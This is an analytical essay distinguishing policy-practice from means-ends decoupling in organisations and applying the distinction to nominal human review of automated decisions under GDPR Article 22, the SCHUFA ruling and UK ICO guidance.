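# Policy-practice and means-ends decoupling, and which of them describes human review of automated decisions

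## The two gaps: between rule and practice, and between practice and purpose

In the sociology of organisations, decoupling means a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what results from them. In policy-practice decoupling, or symbolic adoption, an organisation adopts a policy but its daily work goes on as before. In means-ends decoupling, or symbolic implementation, the organisation may carry out the policy faithfully for years without getting the result the policy was for.

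It matters which gap an organisation has, because the obvious remedy for the first, making people follow the rule, does nothing for the second. The two can be hard to tell apart. Many organisations now use computer systems that make or propose decisions about people, and require a member of staff to review those decisions. If the reviewer opens every file and never changes anything, the organisation has either a rule that nobody really follows or a rule that everybody follows to no effect. Which description fits depends on details in the definitions that are easy to miss.

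### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

Share buybacks are a clear example of the first gap. When a company buys back its own shares, it gives shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or on themselves. In the late 1980s investors were pressing large American companies for this discipline, and many boards responded by approving written buyback plans. The plans typically set a number of shares and a source of funds, but they did not set a date. A company could therefore announce a plan, benefit from the rise in its share price that usually followed, and buy back very few shares.

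*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied this in the share buyback plans of 412 large and medium-sized US companies, with data for 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, against 148 in the five years before. The study followed each plan for five years and found that companies bought, on average, 9 percent of the shares available under the plan each year. The total over a plan's life could be a good deal higher, and the paper does not report how many plans ended with no purchase at all. It also scored each company on its earlier buybacks, from 0 if the company had bought everything it announced to 1 if it had bought nothing, and the average was 0.57.

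Westphal and Zajac's main result is that companies carried out less of their buyback plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured this power with an index of four things: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had arrived after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They attribute the result to executives wanting to keep the cash under their own control, which a strong board would not allow. Companies also bought back less stock when their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left buyback plans unexecuted. Westphal and Zajac interpret this as learning that a company can get away with it.

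Power alone has a small effect. Going by the coefficient in the study's basic model, companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points less per year, against that average of 9. The effect is larger in companies with ties to other firms that had done the same. So the study is better evidence that the gap follows the interests of the people in charge than that their power explains most of it.

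The buyback is a convenient example because anyone can see the gap by comparing the number of shares announced with the number bought, without knowing whether buybacks are good for shareholders or anybody else.

### Why organisations would keep their rules and their work apart

Westphal and Zajac took the idea of decoupling from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the paper from which most later work on the subject descends. Meyer and Rowan, both sociologists, asked why modern organisations have so many formal offices, programmes and procedures when research kept finding that daily work departs from them. They argued that organisations adopt much of this structure because the law, the professions and public opinion regard it as the proper way to do things. A company has a personnel department and a school has a set curriculum partly because an organisation without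 them would look negligent. Having them brings legitimacy, meaning acceptance as proper by those whose support the organisation needs, and legitimacy brings money and survival whether or not the structure improves the work.

This leaves the organisation with two difficulties. First, general rules may not fit particular cases. A government-mandated curriculum may not suit a given class, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Second, the rules come from different sources and contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan consider four solutions and find each only partial. An organisation that rejects the rules loses the support that came with them. One that follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from the outside world will disappoint the people who depend on it. Admitting that the rules don't fit the work discredits the organisation. Promising reform does too, though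 less obviously, because it implies that the present arrangement is wrong.

Organisations instead keep the formal structure, let staff handle cases as the cases require, and avoid looking closely at how far practice differs from the structure. Close inspection, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Managers delegate to professionals, goals become vague, and everyone inside and outside the organisation assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

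Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. The teacher who departs from the curriculum may do so for the pupils' benefit, and Meyer and Rowan hold that people often work hard behind the formal structure to keep the organization running. Westphal and Zajac's executives are less sympathetic, because they were protecting their own discretion over the company's money. But both accounts describe the same kind of gap, and the motive doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a policy is followed.

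The 1977 paper contains a second idea, which got much less attention for a long time. Early on, Meyer and Rowan summarise what March and Olsen, and also Weick, had observed about loosely coupled organisations, whose parts have only weak links to one another. In such organisations, they write, decisions are "often unimplemented, or if implemented have uncertain consequences". The buybacks are an example of unimplemented decisions. When a decision has uncertain consequences, people carry it out but nobody can tell what came of it.

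Later in the paper, Meyer and Rowan give examples that belong with this second half, though they don't separate them from the rest. A sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted medical procedure, and whether the treatment works is less important. Hospitals, they say, "treat, not cure, patients", and try to ignore information about their cure rates. The doctor does turn up and follow the rules, so an inspector who compared the rule with the conduct would find nothing wrong, even if the worker were still ill.

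### From a remark to a second form

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) turned the 1977 remark into a concept in *Decoupling revisited*. They quote it and conclude that the gap between policy and practice is only one of several forms of decoupling. They use auditing as an example, relying on Michael Power's 1997 book on the subject. Organisations do carry out audits, and they set up committees and appoint officers to do so, but this work is separate from their other activities and only loosely related to the organisation's purpose.

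In a longer review of the same year, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) went further, arguing that the usual understanding of decoupling obscures a second form that has become more prevalent and does more damage. As outsiders demand more accountability and transparency, organisations come under pressure to do what their policies prescribe, even where it is unclear how the activity relates to its goal. They describe the results as increasingly complex internal structures, endless reform, and resources diverted from the organisation's core goals. Their claim that this form has become more prevalent rests on a reading of earlier studies, not a count of cases.

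Writers measure means-ends decoupling against different goals. Bromley and colleagues measure a practice against the organisation's core goals. One of their examples is recycling, which a company may do thoroughly though it contributes little to its main business. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, dislike the label for theoretical reasons, but they define it more narrowly, as complying with a policy without achieving the goals the policy is meant to serve. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. A bank that recycles all its paper does nothing for its banking, so it shows means-ends decoupling under the first definition. If less paper ends up in landfill, the policy has achieved its goal, so there is no decoupling under the second. The second definition suits human review, where the question is whether checking decisions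 achieves the purpose of the checking.

By either yardstick, means-ends decoupling is harder to establish than policy-practice decoupling. One has to know what the practice brings about, which usually requires knowing what would have happened without it. Comparing the policy with the practice will not reveal the gap, because the two match. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on corporate social responsibility to move from whether companies implement their activities to how those activities affect the environment and society.

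### An agency that checks before it stops a payment

A public agency that pays benefits might use a computer system to compare claimants' records with other data and propose stopping a payment when something does not fit. A rule requires a member of staff to check each proposal before it takes effect and gives that person the authority to reject it. The proposal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person or case that a computer system makes or proposes. The check is human review, in which a person with formal power to change an automated decision examines it before or after it takes effect. The sociologists above were writing about schools, charities and shareholders, so applying their two terms to an agency like this extends them.

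For a rule to do any good, the agency has to write it, a reviewer has to act on it, a decision has to change, and an outcome has to improve. The improved outcome might be that fewer people lose money they are entitled to. Each step depends on the one before, so the chain can break at any of the three links.

The first gap, between rule and practice, appears when the staff manual requires review, but at the end of each day someone releases all the waiting proposals in one batch and nobody has opened a file. As in the buyback example, the rule exists only on paper. Comparing the manual with a log of who opened which files would show this gap, even without knowing whether checking would have helped. Perhaps the managers want the savings and prefer not to slow them down, as Westphal and Zajac would suspect. Or perhaps, closer to Meyer and Rowan, the rule was never workable with the number of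 staff the agency has. Either way, the agency has a policy that its daily work does not follow, which is called policy-practice decoupling.

Now suppose the chain holds until the last link. The reviewers open the files, telephone claimants, and reject a fair number of proposals, but they reject the wrong ones. For example, they may be persuaded by claimants who argue well but whose payments the system was right to stop, while they let the wrongful proposals through. Decisions have changed, but just as many people lose money that they should have kept. Like the doctor who treats the sick worker by the book, these reviewers follow the rule without achieving its purpose, which is means-ends decoupling.

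The break in the middle is harder to classify. Here the reviewer opens each file, reads the proposal and confirms it, and every payment that the system proposed to stop is stopped. This need not be a failure, since all the proposals may have been correct. But suppose that some were wrong and she confirmed them, as she would have confirmed nearly anything. Review that exists in form but has little or no influence on decisions is nominal review, and it can be described as either kind of decoupling. Someone may call it means-ends decoupling because the rule told staff to check, and she checked, but the checking accomplished nothing. Someone else may call it policy-practice decoupling because checking a proposal requires being prepared to reject it, so a person who would have confirmed anything has not checked, and the agency never carried out its rule.

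These two people may agree on everything the reviewer did, but they disagree about what the rule required her to do, which depends partly on what the law requires of reviewers.

The older literature gives some support to each of them. Near the end of their paper, Westphal and Zajac mention subtler kinds of decoupling in which people follow the letter of a policy but act against its spirit, and a reviewer who confirms everything seems to fit that description well. Meyer and Rowan list ceremonial inspection among the signs that an organisation has separated its rules from its work, and review is a kind of inspection. In the lecture *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*, Westphal argues that researchers have neglected "token change", partly because they took the mere presence of social criteria in performance appraisals as a sign that there was no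 decoupling. Someone who counted confirmed files as reviewed would be making a similar assumption.

Bromley and colleagues, however, say that organisations implement audits even when the audits have little to do with anything that matters. By that standard, the reviewer has implemented the rule on checking. But they also say that policy-practice decoupling, or symbolic adoption, occurs when practices do not result in "meaningful implementation" because the will or the capacity is lacking. A reviewer with too many files to read any of them properly lacks the capacity, so by this definition her case would be policy-practice decoupling even though she acted every time.

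## Whether the failure of a faithfully applied policy is decoupling at all

Scholars agree that an organisation can carry out a policy without achieving anything, but they disagree about whether to call that decoupling, as they do when nobody carries out the policy. The disagreement is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. If an agency's reviewers check every file to no effect, the check may be poorly designed and need replacing with a better one. Or the agency may keep the check mainly because outsiders expect one, in which case a better design may never get much attention.

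### How monitoring could move the gap

The organisations Meyer and Rowan described could keep their rules separate from their work because nobody looked closely. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that demands for accountability have made this harder, in areas from environmental protection to employee morale. An organisation that adopts a policy and ignores it therefore takes a bigger risk than it used to.

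Suppose a legislature starts asking the benefits agency for proof that a person checks every proposal to stop a payment. If the agency still releases the day's proposals in one batch, somebody may find out, and the agency would lose the good reputation that the rule gave it. So its staff begin to check. The legislature counts the checks because they are easy to count. It hasn't asked how many wrongful stoppages they prevent, which is much harder to measure. The agency now follows its rule, and if the rule still does no good, the gap is between the practice and its purpose.

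*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews research on both kinds of decoupling and describes the conditions for each. Policy-practice decoupling occurs where organisations ignore their policies and nobody evaluates, monitors or punishes them. Means-ends decoupling is more likely where formal structures have real effects inside the organisation, staff carry out and evaluate the policies, and daily work changes, but there is little or no evidence that the new work serves the organisation's goals. Staff may continue a practice they can see is of little use because the evaluation and accounting systems require it. This suggests that organisations under this kind of scrutiny have a reason to choose policies that are easy to carry out and count.

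Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to bring more complex structures, perpetual reform and a drain on resources, which seems plausible. Each new procedure needs someone to run it and someone else to report on it, and the hours staff spend on it are lost to other work. If nobody can show whether the last reform worked, nobody can show that another one is unnecessary. Bromley and colleagues give the extreme, invented example of a school that spends all its time and money on planning and has to close because nothing is left for staff. The school's daily work matches its plan perfectly, even though no child learns anything.

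Jabbouri and colleagues report that Short and Toffel studied 7,274 US industrial facilities between 1993 and 2003 and found that facilities were more likely to comply in substance where legal regulation was strong and the threat of sanctions was lower. If that holds more widely, regulation leads organisations to act but threats may not, and fear of punishment can't be the main reason it has become harder for organisations to ignore their own policies.

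### What an opaque field hides

In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) calls a field opaque when observers have trouble finding out what organisations in it do, working out whether a policy causes an outcome, and measuring the results. He was writing about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels that certify fish or timber as responsibly produced.

Wijen traces this trouble to several features of such fields. Behaviour can be invisible, because producers may be far away and a banana looks the same however the grower treated the workers. Many factors can act on one another, and outcomes can feed back into their own causes. Practices can also differ so much from place to place that they are hard to compare, and an organisation that copies its neighbours may copy the wrong thing. He notes that research on the standards themselves has been inconclusive,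 with some studies finding that they did good, others only a modest effect, and others no correlation or a negative one.

His example of a transparent field is athletics, where a few rules are enough and strict drug tests need not get in the way of fair play. Most public services are much less transparent. He also asks whether accredited universities teach better or are just better at pleasing their accreditors.

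An organisation can get away with ignoring its rule when outsiders can't see what people do. Even when they can, it can follow a useless rule for years without anyone noticing, including its own managers, if outsiders can't tell what causes what or what results followed. In the benefits agency, a log of opened files would show most of what people do, but it would still be hard to tell what results followed and what caused them. Someone whose payment the agency wrongly stopped may never complain, so the mistake doesn't reach the records. Even if wrongful stoppages fell, the reason might be a better computer system rather than the checking. Wijen also argues that strict enforcement in opaque fields can itself defeat a policy's goals, but the distinction between the two gaps doesn't depend on that claim.

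### Eighty charities with strategic plans

Bromley and colleagues looked for both gaps in a real population of organisations. They chose strategic planning, in which an organisation writes down its goals and how it will reach them within a set period. Businesses had long done this, but it was fairly new for charities, and funders often asked for it.

The researchers used tax records for 2000 to identify 7,106 charities in the ten counties around San Francisco Bay, and contacted a random sample of 264. Thirty-five refused to take part. The researchers gave up on another 29 after four failed attempts to reach them, and most of those had closed. At each of the remaining 200, they interviewed the executive director, or the board president if volunteers ran the charity, for roughly an hour and a half to two and a half hours. Ninety-three of the 200 had a strategic plan or were writing their first.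 The results cover 80 of these, because in the other 13 the director knew too little about the plan, or would say too little, for the researchers to code the answers.

They coded 24 of the 80, or 30 percent, as symbolic adoption. These charities had a plan, but it didn't affect daily work. Some directors couldn't find it, and the word "doorstop" came up. They coded 49, or 61 percent, as symbolic implementation, because planning had become routine. The director of one youth group compared it with painting the Golden Gate Bridge, a job that never ends. A charity could fall into both groups, and at least seven fell into neither.

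The symbolic adoption group may have been larger than it looks, because 13 charities dropped out. A director who can't describe the plan quite likely runs a charity that doesn't use it. If all 13 belonged in that group, it would be 37 of 93, or about 40 percent.

The larger group has a more serious problem, because Bromley and colleagues did not measure whether planning helped the charities' work. They assigned the code when planning had changed daily routines, even if the charity reported achieving its plan. They called the result symbolic because the leaders did not know for certain whether it served the mission. By "symbolic" they mean that the practice sends a signal to relevant audiences, and they say that the study is not a criticism of planning. The 61 percent is the share of charities that used their plans, in a sector where it is difficult to show what planning achieves, and not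 a rate of failure.

The classification also depended on judgement. Two of the researchers checked the coding on a sample of the organisations and agreed on a charity's group 74 percent of the time.

They then asked which features of a charity went with which outcome. They had too few cases for ordinary regression, which estimates the separate effect of each feature, so they used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome. The shares below come from Bromley and colleagues.

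| Feature of the charity | Symbolic adoption (24) | Symbolic implementation (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to meet a pressing need, often for funding | 88% | 90% |
| Planned as an ordinary part of management | 4% | 22% |
| Planned to serve its mission or identity | 33% | 24% |
| Involved people beyond the director and board | 67% | 90% |
| Planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Felt the economic downturn of 2002–04 | 79% | 69% |
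| Had a new director | 50% | 31% |

Two combinations of conditions accounted for the largest shares of the charities that implemented their plans. In both, the director regarded planning as an ordinary part of management. In one, the charity was also older than average (16 percent), and in the other it had felt the downturn (14 percent). Plans went unused where a new director had drawn up the plan without involving staff or others (21 percent of the charities that didn't implement), and in older charities that planned irregularly, involved few people and were short of money. All the combinations found, including minor ones, cover only about 35 percent of the charities that implemented their plans and 46 percent of those that didn't. Only 12 directors in the study gave a managerial reason for planning, so the pattern rests on very few cases.

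The table gives little support to the idea that outside pressure moves the gap from one link to the next. In both groups, about nine charities in ten had planned because of a pressing need, often a funder's demand, so that need can't explain why some used their plans and others didn't. The differences were inside the charities, mainly in how the director thought about planning and who took part in it. The analysis didn't measure how closely anyone outside checked on the plans, so the study can't directly test the claim about monitoring.

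Eight of the charities were moving from one group to the other. A youth centre had put a great deal of time into a plan because a Human Services Commission required it for a grant. A few years later the director was lightly updating the plan about once a year and said that it didn't change much. An interviewer would have recorded symbolic implementation during the first effort and symbolic adoption a few years later.

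### What researchers have done with the distinction since

Jabbouri and colleagues searched a large business database for articles from 2000 to 2021 that used the vocabulary of decoupling. They found 219, discarded 105 after reading titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 54 after reading the full texts, which left 60. The selection table still contains figures from what looks like an earlier count, and the list of 60 includes three articles twice.

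That list has 31 entries on policies that organisations adopt and don't carry out, 12 on the shift of attention to the newer idea, and 17 on means-ends decoupling. Jabbouri and colleagues conclude that the two forms are complementary, and that modern organisations, which outsiders monitor closely, are less likely to show the older one. Their list doesn't establish that, since more than half of it concerns the older form, including a 2021 study of whether international sports bodies had put their reporting mechanisms into practice. The number of articles on a subject measures researchers' interest in it and is weak evidence of how common it is. A search for the word "decoupling" also misses every study of a failed policy that doesn't use the word.

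The review by Jabbouri and colleagues is more useful for its examples and the gap it identifies. It cites a study by Dick, which found that the number of part-time posts rose only marginally when British police forces introduced part-time working. Jabbouri and colleagues also cite their own earlier study of a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources and still missed the project's goal. They found that studies of decoupling had concentrated on sustainability and on social and environmental standards, and they call for work on other opaque fields, including health care and public services. An agency that pays benefits would be in a field that decoupling researchers have hardly studied.

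### The case against the label

Haack and Schoeneborn's commentary responds to Wijen's 2014 article, but most of it applies equally to Bromley and Powell. They accept that policies often fail for the reasons Wijen describes, but they object that calling these failures decoupling mixes up two problems that have little in common.

An organisation separates its policy from its practice to keep its legitimacy in the face of conflicting demands. The arrangement works as long as outsiders have confidence in it. Once they lose confidence and start to check, they regard the gap as illegitimate and penalise the organisation. Both the phenomenon and its remedy are therefore about how outsiders judge organisations. When the means don't serve the end, however, they are ineffective, insufficient or unsuitable. Correcting this requires looking at costs and benefits, performance and organisational design,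 which are technical matters unrelated to how outsiders grant legitimacy.

Suppose a hospital vaccinates all its nurses against flu, but the vaccine doesn't match the strain that arrives that winter. The hospital carried out its policy in full and the policy failed, so this is means-ends decoupling by the definition that Haack and Schoeneborn attribute to Wijen. But almost every administrative failure also fits that definition, and a label that broad adds nothing to the statement that the policy didn't work.

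Haack and Schoeneborn think the difficulty goes beyond remedies. They place Meyer and Rowan in a tradition that studies how people come to take social arrangements for granted. A scholar in that tradition asks why everyone believes a proper company has a personnel department, and can leave aside whether the department improves anything. They trace means-ends decoupling to functionalism, which treats goals and results as external facts that an observer can measure. This makes it closer to contingency theory, which holds that an organisation performs well when its internal arrangements fit its surroundings. They argue that the two ideas rest on incompatible assumptions, so a single theory can't contain both.

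They therefore argue that ends are not fixed enough for means to be decoupled from them. People often discover what they want by looking at what they can do, then present the result as if it had been the goal all along. The charities are a mild example. Many drew up a plan because a funder required one, and some leaders then came to value planning because it brought staff and volunteers together. If that has become the purpose, planning serves it quite well. Anyone who measured those charities against the original purpose would have to explain why that purpose should count.

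Haack and Schoeneborn are also concerned about clarity. They grant that the everyday word "decoupling" may describe a gap between means and ends quite well, but as a technical term it becomes harder to develop and validate with every meaning that scholars add. They also admit that the concept had problems long before Wijen. In 1996, Tolbert and Zucker had already asked how a decoupled structure could keep its symbolic power once it was widely known to have little effect on behaviour. And much work in institutional theory, which Meyer and Rowan's paper helped to found, mentions social construction only in passing. Haack and Schoeneborn would like scholars to return to the theory's roots, and they believe that the newer form of decoupling leads further away from them.

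### Wijen's reply and what survives of the objection

Wijen (2015) answered Haack and Schoeneborn in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*. He writes that being called functional doesn't particularly bother him. He points out that Meyer and Rowan themselves mention social construction only in passing, and that they do write about means and ends when they say institutional rules "function as myths depicting various formal structures as rational means" to desirable goals. He adds that the policy-practice gap can also be described in functionalist terms, because an organisation that ignores a rule is ignoring something its makers considered effective. In his view, Haack and Schoeneborn haven't shown that the two perspectives are incompatible, and scholars gain by combining compatible perspectives. He calls the suggestion that scholars should study the symptoms of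 symbolic adoption and leave solutions to others "no less than outrageous".

Wijen seems to have the stronger argument about the clash of paradigms, at least for anyone who wants to examine a particular organisation. Westphal and Zajac had to count the shares a company bought to find that it hadn't carried out its buyback plan, so they too relied on external facts. An observer who may count shares may also count wrongly stopped payments, which is harder but doesn't require a different philosophy. Wijen's quotation from Meyer and Rowan is weaker support than he suggests, though, because it concerns what people believe about formal structures, and a structure that people believe to be effective may well be effective. Meyer and Rowan's example of hospitals, which treat patients and try to ignore information about cure rates, would have supported him better.

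He does much less to answer the point about technical matters. He replies that scholars should care about effectiveness and offer practical help, but one can agree and still think ineffective policies belong under another name. The charities described by Bromley and colleagues suggest a better answer, because a plan that staff really use also brings legitimacy. Some charities put theirs on the website, and many leaders saw a clear link between having a plan and getting money, although it was difficult to tell whether planning made the charity any better at its work. In a case like that, outside approval can keep a practice going whatever its results, so how outsiders bestow legitimacy is part of the problem.

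This suggests a narrower idea than the one Haack and Schoeneborn attacked. An organisation shows means-ends decoupling when it carries out a policy, the policy fails, and outsiders' approval helps to keep it in place. A charity that keeps writing plans for its funders after concluding that plans don't help would qualify, but the hospital with the wrong vaccine wouldn't, since it will buy a different one next winter. Neither side of the exchange proposes this, and Wijen's definition doesn't require it, but it keeps what is useful in the newer idea without counting every failure as decoupling.

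The objection about moving ends holds up best, partly because Wijen's reply to it also supports it. Haack and Schoeneborn had suggested that organisations and their critics can come to agree over time about means and ends. Wijen replies that full agreement is unlikely in opaque fields, because arrangements can be interpreted in too many ways and interests differ. The makers of a standard want less pollution, for example, while the firm that adopts it may want access to a market. This is plausible, but it also means that a policy often has no single goal by which to judge whether it failed. In the 2014 article, Wijen dealt with this by judging standards against their developers' goals. That is reasonable if stated, but it assumes that the developers meant what they said, which Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say*, dispute in the case of policymakers.

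Scholars have kept using the term "means-ends decoupling" despite Haack and Schoeneborn's concern about clarity. Jabbouri and colleagues read the exchange as a call for care when combining theories, which makes the two sides sound closer than they were, and then use both labels throughout. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* uses the disputed term in its title. But scholars still distinguish policy-practice from means-ends decoupling in different ways. Mainhagu (2024), in *Les découplages comme des régulations disjointes*, an article on industrial relations, associates the policy-practice form with an intentional choice and the means-ends form with managers who do intend to apply the rules. That doesn't fit the charities very well. The leader of an infertility support group told Bromley and colleagues that its plans had turned out to be fantasies, because the group couldn't afford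 to hire anyone. The plan went unused even though nobody there had chosen to ignore it. So an investigator can't infer means-ends decoupling from an organisation's good intentions.

### Using the pair as a diagnosis

Classifying a real case requires evidence about both conduct and results, and a comparison of the results with a stated goal, noting whose goal it is. Until someone has that evidence, the case should be classified as unknown. Most of the 49 charities probably belong in that category, as does an agency that can prove only that its staff check every proposal. Evidence that a policy is being followed, without evidence of a benefit, is not enough to diagnose means-ends decoupling.

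If the evidence does show that the rule fails, the objection about technical matters becomes a practical question, best answered by seeing how the organisation responds. Suppose an agency's reviewers miss wrongful stoppages because their screens don't show the letters that claimants send in. If a manager learns of this and has the letters added, the failure was a design fault, and the sociology of organisations has little to contribute. If the manager instead replies that the law requires a check, the check took place, and the legislature is satisfied, adding the letters is unlikely to be enough, because the agency has no reason to care whether they help. The legislature would have to start asking for something other than the number of checks.

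The finding also needs a date, because review practices can change. The youth centre's plan took up everyone's time at first, but later the director touched it only once a year. Reviewers' checking could decline in the same way as files pile up or their early enthusiasm fades. A study of the agency in its first months might find careful checking, while one done two years later might find that nobody opens the files.

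Even whether people follow a rule can be hard to judge. Two researchers who knew the charities well disagreed about whether roughly a quarter of them had implemented their plans, even though planning leaves visible traces such as meetings and documents. Bromley and colleagues counted a plan as implemented when it changed daily work. A reviewer who confirms every automated proposal would pass that test, because handling the files fills her working day.

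## The view that nominal review is a rule not carried out

European data protection regulators hold that a person reviews an automated decision only if she has the authority to change it, is competent to judge it, and considers the relevant information before deciding. By that standard, a reviewer who confirms whatever comes up hasn't reviewed anything, so she hasn't carried out her agency's rule. She would have carried it out under a looser standard that required only that the rule take up her working day.

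The sociologists would call an organisation's reliance on her clicks policy-practice decoupling. The regulators and judges who take this view don't use the term. They talk about token gestures, rubber-stamping and symbolic acts, and they are concerned with the legal consequence, which is that the computer took the decision on its own. Placing them on one side of the sociologists' distinction is therefore an interpretation, though their reasoning fits that side closely.

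### Why a click is worth something to an organisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation has to protect the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, that includes letting them contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

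Article 22 doesn't require human review, but it stops applying if a person takes the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. Human review is therefore valuable to an organisation even if it improves no decisions. The word "solely" also leaves room for minimal review, since one click per case will do if any human contribution is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes automated decision-making in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* as a decision made "without any human involvement". Taken literally, that description would exclude a decision that a person approved with one click.

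Regulators rejected the literal reading early on. In guidelines of February 2018, the national data protection authorities, as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO added in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation. The Dutch authority went a little further in a draft of March 2025, arguing that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

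Guidelines don't bind courts, but the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score, and it gave her only the score and a general outline of its method. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose their protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

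The judges considered how much weight the computer's output carries rather than how carefully bank employees read the applications. A loan officer might study every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, and the score could still count as the decision. This is stricter than the regulators' guidelines, under which careful review is enough even if the reviewer agrees with the system. However, the case concerned a score that one company supplies to another, and it is less clear how far the same reasoning applies inside a single organisation.

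In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would make clear that an organisation may leave a decision to a computer even where a human could have taken it. Under such a rule, fewer organisations would need a person to click to approve decisions.

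### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Regulators had used the word "meaningful" in guidance for years, and Parliament put it into statute without defining it. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers may also declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

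*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance from March, lists what it expects of the person involved in an automated decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. She should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also take account of the data behind the decision and have enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails. The ICO expects this for every decision before the organisation applies it to anyone, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

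In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for arriving late, and the HR manager reviews the records and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager did what the flag suggested. A manager can therefore agree with the system and still have reviewed the case, provided they looked at it and could have decided otherwise.

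The ICO found much less of this when it examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested otherwise. *Meaningful human involvement*, a part of the ICO's recruitment report, gives the example of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she rubber-stamped the red rejections, so the computer made those decisions alone.

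The same manager, using the same tool on the same afternoon, followed the rule for the green candidates but not for the red ones. There may therefore be no single answer to whether "the organisation" carries out its review policy. The candidates who miss out on review are also those it is most likely to help, since a candidate the tool has wrongly marked red needs somebody to read the application.

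British law doesn't oblige these employers to review anything either. The ICO says they may either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or let the computer decide and provide safeguards. Under the Act, the safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

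So an employer whose managers click through rejections may be breaking its own policy that managers decide, rather than the rule it seems to be breaking. The law would have let it reject candidates automatically if it had told them and given them a way to object. Because it believed its managers were deciding, it may have done neither, in which case the rejected candidates lose those safeguards.

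The ICO's guidance is still a draft. In its summary *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version before the end of 2026 and a statutory code of practice after it. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming in November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

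### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner gave the name quasi-automation to otherwise fully automated systems that include human beings only to rubber-stamp their output. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media.

Wagner is mainly concerned with liability. Special rules apply to decisions a computer makes alone, and ordinary rules apply to decisions people make. A rubber-stamped decision can escape the special rules because a person took part, even though the ordinary rules are meant for decisions a person really made. The person who approved it may then be held responsible for a decision she couldn't influence. Wagner proposes criteria for telling when a person in such a system has real agency, such as enough time, suitable qualifications and the authority to change the decision.

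This helps to explain why an organisation might want review without influence. Like the companies that announced buybacks and didn't make them, it can gain from placing a person next to the computer, because her presence seems to take the process out of the stricter rules. Wagner shows that this loophole exists, but not how many organisations have put a person there to use it.

Others have since used the term more loosely. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, attributes it to Wagner in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but describes it as a situation in which a system's recommendations influence human decisions. That would cover almost everyone who consults a computer, including a doctor who changes her mind after reading a test result. Wagner's narrower meaning is the useful one here, because a reviewer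 whom the system influences may still influence the decision herself.

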